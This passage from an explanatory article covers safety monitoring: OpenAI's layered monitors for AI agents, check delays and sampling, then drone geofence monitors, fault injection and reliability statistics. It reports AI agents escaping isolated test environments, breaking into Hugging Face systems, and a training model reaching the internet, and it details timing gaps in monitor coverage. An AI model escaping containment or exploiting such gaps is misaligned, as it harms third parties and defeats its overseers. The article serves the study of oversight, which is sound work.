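|---|---|---|
| 0: activation probes | patterns in the model's internal activity | as a first filter, which some sensitive work skips |
| 1: reviewing model | recent conversation, reasoning and tool calls | for that sensitive work, at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work |
| 2: investigating agent | the wider history, with code it can run in isolation | after layer 1 raises a suspicion |
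| 3: automated investigation | network logs and other records from outside the conversation | for sensitive work, before the system alerts a person |
| People | the collected evidence | typically within 15 minutes of the first alert, if it has high priority |

The work that skips layer 0 includes training the most advanced models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and using OpenAI's coding agent Codex internally. A turn in such work can contain many tool calls. If the site's agent read the confidential notes and emailed a contractor within one turn, a check at the end of the turn would find the email only after it had been sent, though it could still prevent the next one.

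OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes for this work. An agent that makes one tool call every ten seconds can make up to 180 calls between two checks, and another 90 in the 15 minutes before a person receives the alert. Some critical alerts pause the work automatically, which removes the 15-minute delay but not the wait for the next check.

Even so, the delays have become shorter. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes the March 2026 system, which reviewed an agent's work only after the session ended. In August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI adopted a rule that halts a flagged process unless staff confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That default is sensible because it stops a flagged process even if the reviewer is asleep or busy.

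How late a check can run depends on the event it is meant to prevent. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test got out of their isolated environment and later broke into systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then replayed the agents' recorded behaviour with its new monitors switched on. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the break-in. That would have been too late to prevent the escape, but probably early enough for people to prevent the break-in.

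The replay is weaker evidence than a live detection. As Diario TI's *OpenAI* points out, the company ran it itself, and nobody has published an independent check. The monitors for misaligned behaviour had also been switched off in the tests where the incident began, so better detection would not have helped without wider coverage. A live case followed in September, when a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the model had already got out, as in the earlier incident.

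OpenAI does not make training wait for every check because investigations take time. It also leaves the reward unchanged when a monitor flags a training sample, so that models do not learn to hide misconduct to protect their rewards. OpenAI therefore has to rely on the barriers around the training cluster to prevent misconduct.

### The cost of logs and reviewers

For the rule about confidential files, the monitor needs one stored fact and a few milliseconds per call. A monitor that judges meaning needs the text, including the files the agent has read, its messages and often its reasoning. The site's log would then contain the text of the confidential hall's files, and the operator would have to protect it as carefully as the originals. The log also has to be safe from later changes. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends storage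 in which nobody can alter a record once it is written.

Reading the log takes computing power. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps and each adds 5,000 words to its history. A monitor that reads the history once at the end reads 100,000 words, while one that rereads everything after each step reads 1,050,000, unless it can reuse its earlier work. Checking at intervals reduces this computation but lengthens the detection delay. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had moved "a lot of compute" to alignment research and its new monitoring systems, according to the newsletter thezvi.

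Lightweight filters reduce the compute needed for monitoring but can keep a whole class of problems from reaching the later layers. OpenAI therefore also sends the reviewing model a random 5% of the activity that its probes do not flag. If the probes miss a certain kind of misconduct and it occurs 20 times, the chance that the sample includes at least one case is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. After 60 occurrences the chance is about 95%, though the reviewing model may still fail to recognise a sampled case as misconduct.

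Human reviewers are the scarcest resource in monitoring agents. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that OpenAI's earlier system had analysed tens of millions of its coding agents' sessions in five months. If a monitor wrongly flagged one in a thousand of ten million sessions, reviewers would have 10,000 false alerts to read. At ten minutes each, this would take nearly 1,700 hours, or two people working full-time for the five months. If the monitor wrongly flagged one session in a hundred, the work would take twenty people.

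Smaller organisations may have no such team. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI's system does not routinely pass outside customers' flagged cases to its own reviewers. Where the software allows it, the system pauses the conversation and leaves the user to judge, and business customers can send alerts to their own security staff. The user then has the same problem as the owner of the keyboard, because someone who has to approve every file the agent opens will soon look for a way to approve them all automatically.

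The site's operator can reserve human review for the few actions that can't be undone. The agent can read files and draft reports without asking. When it tries to email a contractor after reading a confidential file, the monitor can hold the message while a language model compares it with the file, and ask a person only if the model finds a possible leak or is unsure. The delay is usually acceptable because a repair report is rarely useless if it arrives ten minutes later.

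## Measuring a monitor and stating what it shows

An operator who relies on a monitor needs to know how often it fails. Proofs provide only part of the answer, because a verified monitor can still receive a wrong position, report too late, or trigger a response that increases the danger. Waiting for real violations could take years, and each one could hurt somebody. Engineers therefore create dangerous situations on purpose, a method called fault injection.

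### Injecting faults

For P1, the fence rule, an engineer could proceed as follows:

1. List the faults that could take the drone across the fence, such as a navigation program that steers outwards, a position that drifts by 5 m, or lost messages.
2. Choose the place, speed and weather of each test at random from the conditions in which the drone really flies.
3. Inject the fault in a simulator or over an empty field, and record the true position with an instrument that the monitor does not use.
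4. Fly many more hours without any fault to count the false alarms.

The separate instrument in step 3 matters because a drifting position signal would otherwise mislead the monitor and the engineer in the same way.

Some injected faults are harmless. If the position signal freezes while the drone is standing on its pad, there is nothing for the monitor to report, so the absence of an alarm is neither a success nor a miss. The engineer should therefore count hazards instead of faults. A hazard is a situation in which the drone would break the rule if nothing intervened.

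The results apply only to the kinds of fault on the list. Nobody would have injected the repeated spikes that made Qantas Flight 72 dive, because the manufacturer had not listed them as a possible failure.

### Four figures to report

- The miss rate is the share of hazards for which the monitor gives no alarm in time.
- The false alarm rate is the share of safe intervals in which it gives an alarm.
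- The detection delay is the time from the hazard to the verdict.
- The harm from wrong interventions includes damage, injuries and abandoned flights.

A monitor's average delay can be misleading. If the monitor usually reacts within 0.1 seconds but takes two seconds in one case out of 100, the average is only 0.12 seconds. In two seconds, a drone at full speed covers 30 m, but the 48 m switching distance allows only 7.5 m for checking and switching. The engineer should therefore report the longest delay and count every late verdict as a miss.

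Wrong interventions need a separate figure because the harm they cause varies so much. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, describe American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that stalled repeatedly on 12 May 1997. One of its monitors was designed to treat any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible and therefore as evidence of a failed data connection. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that temporarily blanked the cockpit displays while the pilots were trying to regain control. The monitor had followed its specification exactly, so a proof of its code would not have revealed the problem.

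### Judging an intervention afterwards

If an alarm makes a drone brake near its geofence and the drone stays inside, the alarm may have prevented a violation or interrupted a safe flight. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, set out how to judge each decision of a monitor that either allows a planned movement or intervenes. If the monitor allowed the movement, later recordings usually show whether that was right. If it intervened, it changed what happened next, so an engineer has to use data recorded before the intervention to reconstruct what would have happened without it.

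A simulator makes it fairly easy to find out what would have happened without an intervention. Salako and Muhammad cite work by Terrosi and others, who recorded runs without the safety monitor and then replayed them with it switched on. For driving on public roads, Schwall and others had to calculate where a self-driving car would have gone and how other drivers might have reacted. The result depends on their model, so some interventions may be wrongly labelled "justified" or "unnecessary".

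The engineer should record misses and false alarms separately, because even a monitor that never intervenes can have a low total number of errors. If only four of 50,000 decisions called for an intervention, such a monitor would make only four errors. Salako and Muhammad find that when a record omits the type of each error, even an assessor who tries to use it cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

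### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose the engineer divides the drone's flights into a million one-second intervals, 100 of which contain a hazard. The monitor detects 99% of hazards and gives a false alarm in 1% of safe intervals. It catches 99 hazards but also raises false alarms in 9,999 of the 999,900 safe intervals, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real.

| Detection rate | False alarm rate | Hazards caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
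|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 0.98% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 0.99% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 99% | 0.0001% | 99 | 1 | 99% |

Perfect detection would hardly change the share of alarms that are real. To raise that share, the engineer has to reduce the false alarm rate to about the frequency of hazards, which here is 1 in 10,000.

A test with as many hazards as safe intervals hides this problem. With 1,000 of each, the same monitor would catch 990 hazards and raise ten false alarms, so 99% of its alarms would be real. Such a test can be used to estimate the monitor's detection and false alarm rates on normal flights, but not the share of its alarms that would be real.

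A million seconds is about 278 hours, so the monitor in the first row raises 36 false alarms an hour. Some of these may belong to one episode, since a low sun could cause an alarm in every interval for several minutes. An operator will want to know how many episodes occur and how long they last.

### Checking the intervals without an alarm

If the operator investigates only alarms, the monitor's record will contain no misses, however many there were. To find misses, the operator also has to review a random sample of the intervals without an alarm, as OpenAI does with its agents' activity. The reviewer needs better information than the monitor had, such as footage from a fixed camera on the site.

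A small random sample of the intervals without alarms can leave the detection rate very uncertain, even if it contains no missed hazards. In the example, about 990,000 intervals have no alarm. Suppose the operator reviews 1% of them, or 9,900, and finds no missed hazard. If there were 300 missed hazards, a 1% sample would include none of them about 5% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The review therefore rules out more than about 300 misses with 95% confidence. But the monitor caught only 99 hazards, so its detection rate could still be as low as about 25%.

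The operator can learn more by concentrating the reviews where hazards are likely. Suppose 2% of the intervals without an alarm, about 19,800, were recorded close to the fence, and the operator reviews a random half of them. If the review finds no missed hazards, there are unlikely to be more than four near the fence, because five would all escape a half sample only about 3% of the time. If all 99 detected hazards occurred near the fence and the monitor missed at most four there, it caught at least 96% of the hazards in that area. The operator should still review a few intervals from elsewhere, in case the drone's recorded position was wrong.

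### What a clean test record supports

Suppose the monitor catches all 300 hazards that the engineer injects. Its miss rate may still be above zero. If the true rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of no misses is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. At *p* = 1%, this is just under 5%. The engineer can therefore claim, at 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below about 1%. A convenient shortcut is to divide three by the number of tests:

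| Hazards injected, all caught | Miss rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | below 26% |
| 300 | below 1% |
| 3,000 | below 0.1% |
| 30,000 | below 0.01% |

The shortcut is too rough for ten tests, so the first row uses the full formula. If the monitor misses one of the 300 hazards, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

The confidence level describes the testing method. A monitor with a miss rate of 1% or more would pass all 300 tests less than 5% of the time. This does not mean that the monitor tested has a 95% chance of having a miss rate below 1%, because that chance also depends on how likely such a low rate seemed before testing.

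The bound covers only hazards like those injected. If 290 of the 300 tests involved a faulty navigation program and ten a drifting position signal, the results support only a miss rate below 26% for the drifting signal. Similar tests also provide less evidence than varied ones, so running ten scenarios 30 times each may provide little more evidence than running each once. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) therefore uses a model in which one failure can change the probability that the next test also fails.

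An engineer who finds a miss, repairs the monitor and repeats only the failed test cannot claim 300 clean results for the new version. The other 299 results came from the old version, and the repair may have introduced another fault.

### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

Showing that a failure probability is ten times lower requires ten times as many tests. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculate the testing time for a system that may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. At that limit, the system fails on average once in ten billion hours, so testing one copy until it fails would take more than a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

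One proposed shortcut was to remove faults during testing and extrapolate the improvement. In an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, the probability that a program failed on a given input fell from 98% after the first correction to less than 0.1% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended this trend to the level required for the ten-hour mission, assuming ten inputs per second. The engineers would have to remove 23 faults, and the last one would take about 340,000 years to appear, so nobody could check whether the trend continued that far.

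*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) similarly concludes that self-driving cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to show how often they kill or injure people. Existing fleets would need tens or hundreds of years to drive that far.

The shortcut from the previous table explains the lower end of this range. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives the benchmark as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A car would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that it does no worse. Over that distance, a car exactly as safe as the benchmark would cause three deaths on average and have a 5% chance of causing none. A car only slightly safer than the benchmark would therefore need a much longer test.

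In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, a researcher who has worked on the same problem objects that nobody starts from complete ignorance, because developers take precautions that justify some confidence before the first mile. Safe driving then adds to that confidence. But the researcher concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the result depends heavily on the initial confidence.

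Choosing a cautious starting assumption is also hard. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that an assumption that is cautious for one question can be optimistic for another. Suppose one assessor is certain that a monitor fails once in 1,000 uses, while another is 90% sure that it never fails and otherwise expects a failure once in 100 uses. Both expect the same average failure rate, but the first gives the monitor less than a one in 10,000 chance of completing 10,000 uses without a failure, and the second gives it a 90% chance.

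### When the drone and its monitor fail together

If testing cannot show that one program is reliable enough, combining two may seem to solve the problem. Suppose the drone's navigation fails dangerously on one flight in 1,000, and the fence monitor misses one hazard in 100. If the monitor's misses are independent of the navigation failures, a dangerous failure goes undetected on one flight in 100,000.

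Now suppose a tenth of the navigation failures come from a faulty satellite receiver that the monitor also uses. The monitor misses all of these and 1% of the others, or 10.9% in total. An undetected failure then occurs on about 11 flights in 100,000 instead of 1. Improving the monitor's program helps little, because even if it caught every other failure, the faulty receiver would still cause ten undetected failures in 100,000 flights. A second source of position data would help much more. The engineer may not discover the problem if the tests inject only navigation errors, since the measured miss rate would then be 1%.

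A control system and its monitor can also share a weakness because of how they are designed. On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although there was plenty of fuel in other tanks. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and both had known faults. The one that the aircraft's logic rated healthier was in control, but it could not send its commands. A separate device monitored the fuel level and could generate a warning, but another computer ignored that warning unless both control computers had failed. The warning therefore depended on the health of the computers it was meant to check. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms.

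Programs written by separate teams do not necessarily fail independently. Butler and Finelli discuss an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. One explanation is that some inputs are difficult for every program, just as fog can blind two kinds of camera.

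Even a long test may not reveal such a dependence. In an example by Butler and Finelli, each of two programs fails once in 100,000 hours, so if they were independent they would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they instead failed together once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would probably record no joint failure.

### A monitor that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby do not assume that two programs fail independently. Their argument grew out of the safety assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. One has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it contains no faults. The other is hard-wired and so much simpler that an assessor can ask how likely it is to contain any design fault at all, instead of how often it fails.

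Littlewood and Rushby call a system perfect if it will never fail in a critical way, however long it runs. Let *a* be the probability that the main system fails when needed, and *b* the probability that the simple one is imperfect. The argument runs as follows:

1. The pair fails only if both systems fail.
2. A perfect system never fails, so the pair can fail only if the simple system is imperfect.
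3. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect simple system fails whenever the main one does.
4. The probability that the pair fails is then at most *a* × *b*.

The multiplication in step 4 is valid because the simple system either contains a fault or does not, whatever happens on a particular occasion. If *a* and *b* are known, learning that the simple system contains a fault does not change the probability that the main system will fail today. A miss rate cannot be multiplied in the same way, because the same fog could cause both a failure and a miss.

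Nobody knows *a* and *b* exactly, and doubts about one can raise doubts about the other. If the main system fails because its designers misunderstood a requirement, the designers of the simple one may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add *C*, the probability of a cause that defeats both. The bound becomes *C* + (1 − *C*) × *a* × *b*. They consider 1 in 100,000 plausible for *C*, 1 in 1,000 for *a* and 1 in 100 for *b*, which gives about 2 in 100,000. If *a* and *b* were both 1 in 10,000, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but the bound would still be about 1 in 100,000 because of *C*.

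The same reasoning applies to a monitor that watches a system in continuous operation, with failure rates in place of *a* and *C*. For the drone's fence monitor, it has these premises:

- The monitor checks the right property. On Flight 903, even a perfect monitor would have triggered the reset.
- It is simple enough for engineers to examine completely, preferably with a machine-checked proof.
- It has never failed in the final tests. A single failure disproves the claim of perfection, and engineers then have to replace the monitor.
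- The assessor counts shared sensors and other shared causes separately.
- The response to an alarm works. The fallback controller needs its own evidence.

The fence monitor could meet these premises because it compares a few numbers. A network that recognises people could not, since engineers know it makes mistakes. They can measure its error rate, but its errors may coincide with those of the main system.

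The weakest part of the argument is the value of *b*. Littlewood and Rushby admit that nobody has experience in assigning probabilities to imperfection. In a later method by Littlewood and Povyakalo, assessors state only an upper limit for each probability and their confidence in it. If they are 95% confident that *a* is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% confident that *b* is too, they can be 85% confident that the pair fails less than once in 100 million demands. Their combined doubt is at most the sum of 5% and 10%, whether or not the two judgements are independent.

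The argument also has to cover false alarms, which the monitor can cause by itself. Littlewood and Rushby accept a modest probability that the monitor is imperfect if a false alarm only makes pilots work through a checklist. If a false alarm could endanger the aircraft, they want a much lower probability, such as 1 in a million. Unnecessary braking and hovering usually makes the drone miss a few photographs, so the fence monitor is an example of the less serious case.

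### Which assumptions engineers leave out

All these figures depend on assumptions, and the 2025 survey by Li and colleagues shows which ones researchers tend to state. They gave each assumption one or more labels. Of all the labels, 53.8% concerned the model, such as how it simplifies the machine or how closely it matches reality. Only 8.5% concerned sensors and the interpretation of their data, and about 4% concerned the properties of neural networks.

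In the survey, safety guarantees came with stated assumptions about perception less often than performance guarantees did, even though a drone cannot avoid a person it fails to detect. The survey relied on manual labelling of published papers, so it does not show how carefully engineers treat these assumptions in real products. Some authors may have left them out to save space.

An assumption is most useful if someone can test it. "The sensors work reliably" is too vague for a program to check because it doesn't specify anything to count. Li and colleagues mention a study by Yang and Ozay that limits how many measurements may go missing within any window of a given length. A program on the drone could count missing readings and report when they exceed that limit.

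Li and colleagues recommend that authors state the starting conditions, the required sensor quality and the relevant properties of any neural network, and show how the result changes when these vary. For random effects, they want authors to report both the accepted risk of failure in operation and the risk that the collected data were misleading. The claim based on 300 clean tests has this form, with a miss rate of 1% and a 5% chance that a worse monitor would have passed.

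### Writing the claim

Zheng and colleagues propose written contracts that list what a learned component assumes and what its outputs should satisfy. They want engineers to update these contracts whenever the model, its training data or its operating conditions change. A claim about a monitor needs the same care. The following form applies this idea to P1, using the drone from the earlier calculations and invented test results:

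| Part of the claim | Entry for the fence monitor |
|---|---|
| Property | The drone never leaves the fence, G(*d* > 0). |
| Assumptions | It starts in the recoverable set and never exceeds 15 m/s. The fallback controller can always brake at 3 m/s². The position error is at most 3 m, and the map is correct. |
| Observation | The monitor receives position and speed every 0.1 seconds. It treats a missing reading as a reason to switch. |
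| Response | At the switching distance for the current speed, the fallback controller takes over within 0.4 seconds, brakes and hovers. |
| Measured figures | There were no misses in 300 injected hazards, so the miss rate is below 1% at 95% confidence for the listed faults. In 500 flight hours without injected faults, there were six false alarms, two of which ended a flight early and none of which caused damage. The longest time from crossing the switching boundary to the fallback taking over was 0.47 seconds. |
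| Who checks the assumptions | A technician tests the brakes every month, and the pilot cancels flights above the wind limit. The site manager confirms the map after every change. A program compares two position sources during the flight and alerts the pilot if they disagree by more than 3 m. The engineer repeats the tests after every software update. |
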